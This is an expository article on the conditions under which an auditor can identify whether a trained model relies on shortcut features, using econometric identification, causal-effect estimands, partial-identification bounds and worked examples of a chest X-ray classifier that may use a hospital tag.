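# Identification conditions for detecting when a model relies on shortcut features

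## Shortcut reliance as a problem of identification

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that helps a model predict the right label in its training data but no longer helps where people intend to use the model. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases like this from across the field. In one, a neural network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well using little information about the lungs.

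High accuracy on held-out test data does not tell an auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge a trained model, whether the model relies on a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on new images with the same layout. The small network they trained had learned location, but this became visible only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

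Economists call this kind of difficulty an identification problem. They ask whether unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine the quantity they care about. For a suspected shortcut, the question is which evidence about a model, under which assumptions, would show whether the model relies on it.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

A compact definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They split the input into a core part C and a shortcut part S ("spurious", in their wording), and S has to meet two conditions with respect to the label Y:

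- In the training data, S and Y are dependent given C. Someone who already knows C can still improve a guess about Y by looking at S.
- In the intended use, S and Y are independent given C. Someone who knows C gains nothing from S.

The core feature is the one the decision is supposed to rest on, and it stays predictive when the model is used. For example, a model might predict COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Among patients whose lungs look equally cloudy, those whose scans carry the tag of a hospital with many COVID-19 patients are more likely to have the disease. The model loses this extra information at a new hospital whose scans have a different tag or none.

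Tanaka and colleagues study a setting where they can check the second condition almost by construction. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem, using numerical summaries of the problem. The two algorithms respond only to the order of the values they receive, so stretching the values without reordering them leaves the correct prediction unchanged. A model with access to all the summaries had an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to summaries that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. In most audits, nobody can prove what the right answer does not depend on.

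The definition has trouble with two cases. First, if C settles the label completely, nothing can add to it, so location would not count as a shortcut in the stars-and-moons task, where shape already gives the answer. We can avoid this by reading C as what a model can actually extract from the input, which is normally imperfect, as with a bird half hidden by reeds or a faint opacity. The shortcut does add information to this imperfect version. Second, a feature that went with the label in training may go against it in use. It then still carries information, but with the opposite sign. Researchers reasonably call such features shortcuts too, because a rule learned in training fails even more badly when the correlation reverses than when it disappears.

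Other definitions exist. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified definition and sort the literature into three groups, based on distribution shift, causality and robustness.

In the distribution-shift view of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut feature helps on data drawn in the same way as the training set but fails on data that differ systematically from it. This definition is based on performance, so it does not require an explanation of why the association broke. However, it cannot be applied until someone specifies the new data, and a feature can fail under one shift but remain useful under another.

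*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) is the main text for the causal view. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to examine the open paths between a feature and the label, which are the routes along which a statistical association can arise. A feature is a shortcut if at least one of those paths is not conserved between the training setting and the setting of use. When a model predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays, for example, lung opacity is a legitimate feature because the disease clouds the lungs in every hospital. The hospital's watermark is a shortcut because it is associated with the disease through infected patients ending up in particular hospitals, and that path disappears when the model is used elsewhere. The number of ribs has no open path to the disease, so it is not a shortcut either.

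Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on whether the path between it and the label persists in deployment. Li and colleagues summarise this view too loosely when they say that a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. Lung opacity is a consequence of COVID-19, not a cause, yet it is not a shortcut. And one of the diagrams in Bellamy and colleagues shows a shortcut that affects the label in training but not in deployment.

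The robustness view, which Li and colleagues trace to Ilyas and colleagues (2019), treats a shortcut as an adversarially brittle feature, meaning that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can flip the feature and the prediction with it. This view picks out a different set of features. A hospital's stamp is a shortcut even though no imperceptible change can remove it. A faint texture that reflects real disease might be brittle yet remain predictive in every hospital.

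Li and colleagues add their own definition, which takes pairs of inputs that agree in one feature and differ in another, and compares how far the model's errors follow each feature. The definition depends on the model, and one of their theorems implies that, wherever a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it. This dependence may be convenient for a theory of training, but it is a drawback for an audit because it merges a fact about the data with a fact about the model.

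The definition by conditional independence distinguishes the two. Like the causal view, it emphasizes persistence, but it doesn't require a diagram. In practice, judging whether the second condition will hold still takes considerable knowledge of hospitals. Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on how the model is used. If a model is used only in the four hospitals that supplied its training data, and their patients do not change, the watermark stays informative and is not a shortcut there.

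### Present, encoded, used, harmful

Saying that a model "has a shortcut problem" can mean any of four things. The data may contain a shortcut. The model may encode the shortcut, meaning that it can be decoded from the model's internal activations. The model may use the shortcut, so that its output would change if the feature changed. Or the model's use of the shortcut may cause harm. Researchers often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

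Whether a shortcut feature is present depends on the data and the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for the association in the data and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on it. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling produces. Waterbirds really do appear over water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that happens to occur only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. A model can use either kind of correlation but need not. According to Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, which features a model uses depends on how reliably they indicate the training labels and how easily the model can extract them from the input. A shortcut feature that is predictive but hard to extract may therefore go unused.

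To test whether a model encodes a feature, researchers train a simple classifier, often called a linear probe, to predict the feature from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that anything downstream depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic strings in which models came to encode properties incidentally, and concludes that probe accuracy is a poor measure of what a model relies on. For *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers took the trials that a language model had answered incorrectly and trained a linear probe on its final layer to predict the correct answer. The probe's accuracy was 0.739, about 37 times chance, which means that the correct answer was readable from the activations in most of these trials.

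Here the unused information is core information, but the same logic applies to a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues (2021) go further and find that ordinary probing performance does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. They prefer to remove the property from the activations and see how behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates their argument.

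Here, "reliance" means use, which is the change in a model's output caused by changing a feature while the rest of the input stays fixed. A model must in some way compute a feature to use it, so use implies encoding, at least briefly somewhere in the network. However, a model can encode a feature without using it.

Showing that reliance on a shortcut is harmful also requires knowing the setting in which the model is used. A common measure of harm is worst-group error, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents formally. It is calculated by splitting the data by label and spurious attribute, computing the average loss in each group, such as landbirds photographed over water, and taking the largest. A model can use the background and do no harm if it will only ever see birds in their habitats. It can also do badly in a group for reasons unrelated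 to any shortcut. Tanaka and colleagues encounter this second problem with algorithms that respond to the values and not just to their order. Stretching the values changes the correct answer for these algorithms, so a fall in R² may mean only that the model failed to follow the change. They therefore treat the fall as proof of a shortcut only where the correct answer provably stays the same.

### Supply, demand and the limits of data

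The textbook example of an identification problem comes from economics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", credits its discovery to Philip Wright in 1915. Economists had plotted the price of pig iron against the quantity sold and found what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve, as if buyers wanted more iron when it cost more. Wright pointed out that it was a supply curve. The demand curve had shifted from year to year while the supply curve stayed roughly fixed, so their intersections traced out the supply curve.

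Every recorded sale lies on both curves at once. That is why price and quantity alone do not reveal either. Write P for price and Q for quantity, both as deviations from their averages:

- supply: Q = aP + ε
- demand: Q = bP + U

Here a and b are the slopes, and ε and U are random shocks that move the curves. Suppose that years of records show price and quantity to be normally distributed and uncorrelated, each with variance 1. A supply slope of 1 and a demand slope of −1, with unrelated shocks, would produce this same distribution. So would slopes of 2 and −0.5, or any other pair whose product is −1. These explanations are observationally equivalent because they imply the same distribution of price and quantity, even though they imply different effects of a tax on the market.

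More sales records would not help, because they would only show more precisely that the correlation is zero. Data on buyers' income might. Suppose the economist also observes income Z and is willing to assume that it affects demand, does not enter the supply equation and is independent of the shocks. Demand becomes Q = bP + cZ + U. Solving the two equations shows that a unit of extra income changes price by c/(a − b) and quantity by ac/(a − b). The ratio of the second change to the first is a, the slope of supply. If a rise in income raises price by 1 and quantity by 0.5, then a is 0.5. This requires c to be nonzero, since otherwise both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. It also requires that income not enter the supply equation, which no amount of data on P, Q and Z can prove.

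Lewbel defines identification in terms of φ, everything one could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand, and θ, the quantity of interest, which causal researchers call the estimand. The model, in the econometric sense, is the set of all possibilities that the assumptions allow. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if some φ is compatible with both. If no two different values are observationally equivalent, θ is point identified.

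Often the data and assumptions narrow θ to a set of possible values, called the identified set, but not to a single value. θ is then partially identified. In the market above, the product of the slopes of supply and demand has to be −1, so an economist who knows from other work that the slope of demand lies between −2 and −1 can conclude that the slope of supply lies between 0.5 and 1.

The distinction between too little data and the wrong kind of data recurs throughout this literature. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes statistical inference as the study of "how" to learn from data, and identification analysis as the study of "what" one can learn. It quotes Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 and wanted to separate the variability of finite samples from the limits that remain with an infinite number of observations. A larger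 sample can narrow a wide confidence interval, but an unidentified quantity requires another kind of observation or another assumption. In that case a larger sample makes the problem slightly worse in one respect, because the estimate becomes very precise even though it may be wrong.

Lewbel writes that identification "always requires a model", even in a pure experiment, where researchers still need assumptions to rule out problems such as measurement error and people leaving the study.

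Research on the internals of neural networks has begun to borrow this vocabulary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that without identifiability the data cannot separate one hypothesis about a model from another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name three things before making a claim: the estimand, the manipulations they can perform, and the set of explanations they cannot distinguish using those manipulations. On their account, a probe and an intervention have different estimands: the probe measures whether a concept can be decoded from the activations, and the intervention measures how the output changes when the concept is altered. A probe can be highly accurate whatever the intervention would show, because something else in an earlier layer may drive both the activations and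 the output.

### The effect of a feature on an output

The estimand for reliance comes from the study of medical treatments and social programmes. In the potential-outcomes notation, which Lewbel takes from Donald Rubin, each person has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over everybody.

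No one can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) gives the example of surgery, where doctors see how a patient fares after the operation but not how that patient would have fared without it. Random assignment still identifies the average treatment effect. It makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their mean outcomes equals that effect. Without random assignment, the same conclusion requires further assumptions, chiefly overlap (treated and untreated cases both occur among otherwise similar people) and ignorability (among similar people, treatment is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome).

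To carry this over to a classifier, let the feature be the treatment and the model's output the outcome. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a binary concept S on the output f of an image classifier as

E[f(image) | do(S = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(S = 0)].

The "do" means that someone sets S to a value, rather than selecting images that already have it. The average is over images drawn from the process that generates them. For a hospital tag, this is the mean score if every X-ray had the tag minus the mean score if none did.

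An average effect near zero does not show that a model does not use a feature. Suppose a polite phrase raises a model's score by 0.3 on half of all texts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the phrase changes every score. For this sort of reason, *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, mainly targets the effect on individual texts.

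The effect in question is the feature's effect on the model's prediction. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) notes that if setting a feature changes the prediction, this does not in general mean that the feature changes the real outcome. For example, a hospital tag does not cause COVID-19, but it may still cause the model to give a high score.

### Why running the model does not settle the matter

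An auditor can run a model twice on the same input with one entry changed, whereas a doctor cannot have a patient live the same year twice. This gives the auditor a real advantage when the feature in question is itself an input entry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. A model takes two binary inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. In the data, however, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The average output is therefore 1 among cases with x₂ = 1 and 0 among cases with x₂ = 0, which wrongly suggests that the output depends entirely on x₂. If we instead set x₂ by hand and let x₁ vary as it normally does, the average output is 0.5 for either value of x₂. This test correctly shows that x₂ has no effect, and it takes a few lines of code.

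Most suspected shortcuts, unlike x₂, are spread over many inputs. An X-ray classifier takes in pixels, and no single pixel is "hospital tag". A reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies for use in training, takes in text tokens, and "politeness" is spread over word choice, length and tone. Some shortcuts are hard even to describe. Bellamy and colleagues mention that X-ray machines from different manufacturers leave slightly different signatures in the image, which are invisible to the eye but which a model can pick up. To change such a feature, someone has to decide which edits to the pixels or words change it and nothing else. That decision is an assumption that the model's outputs cannot confirm. For example, a rewrite that makes a reply politer usually also makes it longer, so if the score rises, either change could be the reason.

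The same difficulty affects methods that represent a concept by a direction in the model's activations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that looks only at whether an animal is black or white. If the concept "cat" and the colour are correlated in the sample, their directions may lie close together, and a method that measures association will attribute colour's influence to "cat". Joshi and colleagues generalise the point, arguing that nobody can tell whether a model responds to sentiment or to topic without having seen one vary while the other stays the same. They compare the situation to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

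A second problem is that edits may leave the range of real inputs. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, setting x₂ by hand creates cases with x₁ ≠ x₂, which never occur in the data. This is harmless for a function as simple as theirs, but it may not be for a large network given inputs unlike anything in its training, such as an X-ray with a grey rectangle where the tag used to be. If the X-ray's score drops, the cause may be either the missing tag or the rectangle. Lewbel notes a similar limit in laboratory work, where one can learn how an outcome depends on temperature only at temperatures at which the experiment can run. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ also agree on every input in the data, so the difference between them matters only if the intended use will include inputs on which x₁ and x₂ differ. Edits remain worth attempting because this is exactly the concern with shortcuts.

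Even if an auditor could get past both difficulties and measure the exact effect of every feature on the output, those measurements would not show which feature is the legitimate one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a version of this for the training data. In their example, X₁, X₂ and the label are binary, and the data are pooled from two environments, such as two hospitals. In one world, X₁ is the stable feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ is a by-product of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In another world, X₂ is stable and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while X₁ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the two environments are pooled in equal parts, the two worlds produce the same joint distribution. Both features agree with the label in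 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The pooled data therefore cannot show which feature is core and which is spurious.

Lin and colleagues then built both worlds from coloured handwritten digits, with shape as the stable feature in one and colour in the other, and trained models on them. A method that guesses at the environments reached 67.2% accuracy in a shifted test when shape was stable, but only 17.8% when colour was. It had a built-in preference for shape, an assumption that is reasonable for digits but can be wrong. A related method that received the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. The labels were an additional kind of observation, like buyers' income in the market example.

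Environment labels are not always available, and they show only which associations have been stable so far. Bellamy and colleagues hold that only causal knowledge from experts can distinguish shortcut features from legitimate ones. The distinction also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy the spurious one. A model that relies on the background would then be using a legitimate feature, even though its weights and outputs would be the same.

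### What an auditor may have to work with

How much of this an audit can settle depends on the auditor's access. An auditor is in the weakest position with only a file of past inputs, the model's scores, and perhaps the true labels and some measured attributes. From these, the auditor can learn how scores vary with the tag among the cases in the file. The economist with only prices and quantities is in the same position.

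An auditor who can query the model, often called having black-box access, chooses its inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor inspect it prospectively and as often as needed. Queries let the auditor identify the effect of any change they can make to an input, but do not provide a way to make an input "less polite".

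White-box access adds the weights, and with them the activations and gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) says this allows stronger attacks, more thorough interpretation of the model, and fine-tuning. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since one sets a minimum level of access and the other argues that this minimum is too low. In principle, unlimited queries to a deterministic model would determine its entire input-output behaviour, and the weights cannot add to that. But the weights let the auditor find revealing inputs much faster, test what the model encodes, and intervene on activations in the middle of a computation, which queries cannot do. If the auditor claims that a direction in the activations represents the hospital, that is a further assumption to defend.

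*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also describes outside-the-box access, which means access to training data, documentation and the developer's own evaluations. Evidence that the data contain a shortcut comes from this kind of access, which white-box access does not usually include.

An auditor is in the strongest position when they can retrain the model. They can then break the link between tag and disease in the training data, train again and compare the results. This is as close as anyone gets to a randomised experiment on the training process. It shows what the training procedure tends to produce from data with and without the shortcut, which is slightly different from showing whether the deployed model relies on it. The deployed model is the product of a single run, and another run from a different random start may learn a different rule that fits the data equally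 well.

### Two models that look alike

An example illustrates the difference between association and reliance. Let C be the core feature, say lung opacity, and S the shortcut, say a hospital's tag. Both are binary, each is present in half of all images, and they have the same value in 90% of images. Model A outputs the score 0.1 + 0.8C, and model B outputs 0.1 + 0.8S.

| Opacity C | Tag S | Share of images | Score of A | Score of B |
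|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The formulas show how much each model relies on the tag. Adding the tag to an image while keeping the lungs the same has no effect on A's score but changes B's by 0.8. Yet the two models return the same score on 90% of images. A's score even predicts the tag, although the tag has no influence on A. Guessing "tag" when the score is 0.9 and "no tag" when it is 0.1 is right 90% of the time.

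An auditor with recorded outputs might start by comparing the average scores of images with and without the tag. For B the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.80. A ignores the tag, but 90% of the tagged images show opacity and only 10% of the untagged images do. Its averages are therefore 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, a difference of 0.64. A model that depends only on the tag, with the score 0.18 + 0.64S, would produce the same two averages as A.

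## What recorded predictions can and cannot show

An auditor with records of past cases can do better than compare two averages. An observational probe is a measurement that uses only these records, without changing the images or the model.

### Comparing like with like

The weakest probe is the raw difference in average score between tagged and untagged images, which was 0.80 for model B and 0.64 for model A. Model A does not use the tag, so its difference comes entirely from opacity.

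The auditor can remove this influence by comparing tagged and untagged images with the same opacity. A gives 0.9 to images that show opacity and 0.1 to the rest, with or without a tag, so the difference within each level of C is 0. For B, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at both levels. These are the true effects, and the auditor has found them without running either model. All the information comes from the 10% of images in which the tag and the opacity disagree.

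If the difference varies between levels, the auditor weights each level by its share of the images:

average effect = Σ P(C = c) × [E(f | S = 1, C = c) − E(f | S = 0, C = c)]

The right-hand side equals the effect of adding the tag only under ignorability and overlap, which Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, define for treatments in general. For a feature of an image they become:

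- Ignorability: among images with the same C, the presence of the tag is unrelated to anything else that moves the score.
- Overlap: at every value of C, both tagged and untagged images occur, so 0 < P(S = 1 | C = c) < 1.

Ignorability is easier to think about for a model than for a patient. A deterministic model's score depends only on the input, so anything that could confound the comparison must be in the image, though it may not be in the auditor's file. Suppose a third model ignores the tag and gives the score 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4H, where H is 1 if the image comes from a portable X-ray machine and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the tagged hospital uses portable machines for 90% of its images and the others use them for 20%, regardless of opacity. Within each level of C, tagged images score higher on average by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.28. Confounding can also hide reliance on the tag, if the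 tag lowers the score by as much as the more frequent use of portable machines raises it.

One remedy is to record more features and compare only images that agree on all of them, but each added feature can make matches harder to find. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that a richer set of measured features makes ignorability more plausible but comes closer to predicting the treatment perfectly, at least for some groups. In the X-ray case, the machine, the exposure settings and the patient's position may together identify the hospital, and then no untagged image would match a tagged one on everything else.

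Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) face the same trade-off with text in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They want to estimate the effect of one attribute, such as humour, on readers, with the rest of the text following the same distribution whether or not the attribute is present. Because the rest of the text can't be described completely, they replace it with a shorter numerical summary, such as a language model's embedding. A detailed summary predicts readers' responses well but has many values at which the attribute almost always or almost never occurs. The few exceptions then receive very large weights and dominate the estimate. They argue that overlap is still a reasonable assumption because no summary is complete enough to determine the attribute. That is true, but the same omissions that preserve overlap can bias the estimate.

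*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a summary similarly for models that learn from people's choices between two replies. Hardly any prompt occurs with every possible pair of replies, so overlap in the raw text is a demanding assumption. The paper instead assumes that a set of underlying variables captures everything about the prompt and the replies that matters to the choice, and that the combinations of these variables overlap. An auditor can do the same, but then has to defend the claim that the summary includes everything the model uses.

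### Errors where the tag and the diagnosis conflict

If nobody has measured opacity, an auditor who knows the diagnoses can look at sick patients without the tag and healthy patients with it, since in these cases the tag suggests the wrong diagnosis. A high error rate in these cases is direct evidence of harm to those patients, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the tag, because the same images may be hard to classify for other reasons.

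Suppose the file has 1,000 images and a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of disease. The tag and the opacity agree in 900 images, and the diagnosis agrees with both in 882 of these and with neither in 18. In the remaining 100, the diagnosis matches the opacity 60 times and the tag 40 times. The tag and the diagnosis therefore conflict in 18 + 60 = 78 images. B gets all 78 wrong. A gets 18 of the 78 wrong (23%) and 40 of the other 922 wrong (4%).

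A's error rate rises from 4% to 23% because opacity predicts COVID-19 less well in those 78 images. This could happen if the tagged hospital specialises in severe lung disease, so that its COVID-19 patients have more visible opacity and its other patients often have opacity from another cause. An auditor who saw the rise might well conclude, wrongly, that A relies on the tag. A fall in accuracy on an external test set is ambiguous in the same way, since the new images may be harder.

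The next table compares these results with what happens if the tag and the opacity agree in every image.

| | A, 90% agreement | B, 90% agreement | A, 100% agreement | B, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in scores | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Difference within levels of opacity | 0 | 0.80 | undefined | undefined |
| Error rate where tag and diagnosis conflict | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
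| True effect of the tag | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

At 100% agreement, the two models' records are identical. Both models return 0.9 when an image has opacity and a tag, and 0.1 when it has neither. The comparison within levels cannot be computed, because there are no untagged images with opacity. The other two probes still produce numbers, but they are the same for both models. Cases where the diagnosis contradicts the tag don't help, because the diagnosis then contradicts the opacity too, and A and B make the same mistakes. Conflict between the tag and the label is therefore not enough for overlap. The tag must also differ in some images from the feature that the model might be using instead.

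### Bounds without overlap

The record at 100% agreement still rules some things out. Let u be the score that an image with opacity would get if someone removed its tag, and v the score that an image without opacity would get if someone added one. Half the images are of each kind, so the average effect of the tag is

½(0.9 − u) + ½(v − 0.1) = 0.4 + (v − u)/2.

The file contains neither u nor v. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the effect can range from −0.1 (when u = 1 and v = 0) to 0.9 (when u = 0 and v = 1). Model A has u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, which gives an effect of 0. Model B has u = 0.1 and v = 0.9, which gives an effect of 0.8.

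These are the no-assumption bounds of the economist Charles Manski. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) gives the general method of replacing every missing outcome with its lowest and then its highest possible value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates the idea with a survey of homeless people, some of whom the researchers cannot find six months later. The share who now have a home lies between what it would be if none of the missing people had one and what it would be if all of them did.

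For scores between 0 and 1, the interval for an average effect always has width 1, half its width without data. It also always contains zero, so this method can never prove that a model relies on a feature. If the scores have no limits, as is often the case for reward models, the bounds are infinite.

Adding assumptions narrows the interval. Suppose the score never falls when either feature is added to an image. Removing the tag from an image with opacity then leaves its score, u, between 0.1, the score of an image with neither feature, and 0.9. By the same reasoning, v is also between 0.1 and 0.9. The effect of the tag must then be between 0 and 0.8. The assumption about the tag rules out a negative effect, and the assumption about opacity lowers the upper limit from 0.9 to 0.8. Models A and B are at the two ends of this interval, so further analysis of this record could not tell them apart.

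A neural network need not behave this way. A tag might raise the score of a clear image and lower the score of a cloudy one. In *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification*, Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) list other restrictions that analysts impose, such as smoothness and convexity, and add transformations known to leave the effect unchanged, such as rotating an image. They find that this narrows the bounds. The narrower bounds are reliable only if the assumed symmetry holds, and a classifier trained on upright X-rays may well treat a rotated one differently.

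### What can replace overlap

Cai and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition on an analyst's assumptions for the data to determine a single value for the average outcome. Roughly, any two permitted explanations of the data that imply different average outcomes must also differ in something the analyst can observe. If the analyst permits every possible distribution of outcomes, a failure of overlap at some value of the measured features violates this condition. Point identification without overlap therefore requires restricting the allowed distributions.

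One restriction that works is to require the average outcome to be a polynomial in the measured features. For example, suppose opacity runs from 0 to 10, and all images above 5 carry the tag while none below 5 do, so overlap fails everywhere. Suppose also that the scores follow the line 0.4 + 0.05 × opacity among tagged images and 0.1 + 0.05 × opacity among untagged ones. The polynomial assumption lets the auditor extend both lines past 5, because a polynomial that is known over an interval is known everywhere. The tag then adds 0.3 at every level of opacity.

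This is a bold assumption for a large network, because the worry about shortcuts is that the model may behave differently on combinations missing from the data. It also doesn't help in the running example, where opacity is only present or absent. The tagged images then supply a single point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

An auditor may instead settle for a narrower question. Cui and Li (2025) show in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* that, given ignorability, an average effect remains identifiable if cases certain to have the treatment, or certain not to, get zero weight. A common choice is to weight each case by e(1 − e), where e is its probability of treatment. At 90% agreement, e is 0.9 for images with opacity and 0.1 for images without it, so every image gets a weight of 0.09. At 100% agreement, every weight is zero, so the weighted average is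 undefined.

### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

Auditors can check overlap for the measured features by counting images, but they cannot check ignorability this way because it concerns features missing from the file. Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that ignorability holds exactly with a limit on how badly it fails.

Cui and Li build on a version called the marginal sensitivity model. It compares the odds that an image carries the tag given the measured features with the odds given both the measured and hidden features. The analyst assumes that the two differ by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ = 1, adding the hidden features does not change the odds, so ignorability holds.

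In the example of the model that responds to portable machines, 90% of images with opacity carry the tag, so the odds of a tag are 9 to 1. With Λ = 2, the odds given any hidden feature must lie between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1, which is a probability between 82% and 95%. This also limits the scores that nobody observed. Tagged images with opacity score 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.5 in 10%. If someone added a tag to the untagged ones, a score of 0.5 would be between half and twice as common among them as among the tagged images, so it would occur in 5% to 20% of cases.

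The same reasoning applies to tagged images that lose their tag. Untagged images with opacity score 0.9 in 20% of cases, so the range is 10% to 40%. Combining the two ranges puts the effect of the tag among images with opacity between about 0.20 and 0.32. An auditor who trusted Λ = 2 would conclude that the model relies on the tag.

That conclusion is wrong, because Λ = 2 is too small. The interval first reaches zero at Λ = 8, which is the true strength of the confounding in this example. Among images with opacity that were not taken on a portable machine, the odds of a tag are 9 to 8 instead of 9 to 1. The auditor has to judge whether some unrecorded feature could shift the odds eightfold. This is quite plausible for a tag that marks a whole hospital, with its own machines and habits, but it might not be for a stray phrase in a text.

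A single limit may be unrealistic when a few cases are extreme, such as when every image from one ward carries the tag. Cui and Li therefore allow a chosen share of cases to violate the limit by any amount, and the probability of treatment in those cases may even be 0 or 1.

For text, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael bound the bias from an incomplete summary by σν·C_Y·C_D, where σ measures how badly the summary predicts the outcome and ν grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst can estimate σ and ν but has to choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted text might explain of the outcome and of the weights, respectively. Dividing the size of the estimated effect by σν gives a "robustness value". The larger it is, the more the omitted text would have to matter before the effect could change sign.

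### Which feature is the core

Even if the auditor has established that B relies on the tag, this is a fault only if the tag is the shortcut. A record of features and diagnoses cannot show whether it is. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a short proof of this for two features.

On one reading of the data, opacity is the core feature and the tag is the shortcut. On the other reading, it is the reverse. Both readings have the same joint distribution of features and diagnoses. The cases that test a model are those in which the core feature points to the right diagnosis and the shortcut to the wrong one:

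| Image | Diagnosis if opacity is the core | Diagnosis if the tag is the core |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, no tag | sick | healthy |
| Tag, no opacity | healthy | sick |

The two images have opposite labels under the two readings, so any answer a classifier gives for an image is right under exactly one of them. Each image makes up half of the conflicting cases, so a classifier's accuracies under the two readings sum to 100%, and no classifier can exceed 50% under both. Model A scores 100% if opacity is the core feature and 0% if the tag is, and Model B scores the reverse. A classifier that calls both images sick scores 50% under either reading.

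Alavi calls this result folklore and points to the earlier work by Lin and colleagues on pooled environments.

### Independence tests and the direction of cause

An auditor who knows how the data were generated can run a further kind of test. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant to a feature if its prediction for each input would be the same whatever value the feature had taken. This is a stricter condition than the feature having zero average effect on predictions. They show that an invariant model's predictions must show certain statistical patterns in recorded data, and that these patterns depend on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

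In the X-ray case the label Y causes the input X, because the disease clouds the lungs. Suppose the hospital and the disease are associated only because of where sick people go. An invariant model will still give higher average scores at the tagged hospital, because it has more sick patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, its scores should be independent of the hospital, which is written f(X) ⊥ S | Y.

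Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so in this case the text affects the label. Suppose reviews in one product category collect more votes because the people who shop there are generous. An invariant model uses only the parts of the text that the category does not affect, so its scores should have the same distribution in every category, f(X) ⊥ S, without conditioning on the label. Conditioning on the label would create an association between score and category. Among reviews that readers voted helpful, those from a category with stingy voters had to be better written, so an invariant model may score them higher.

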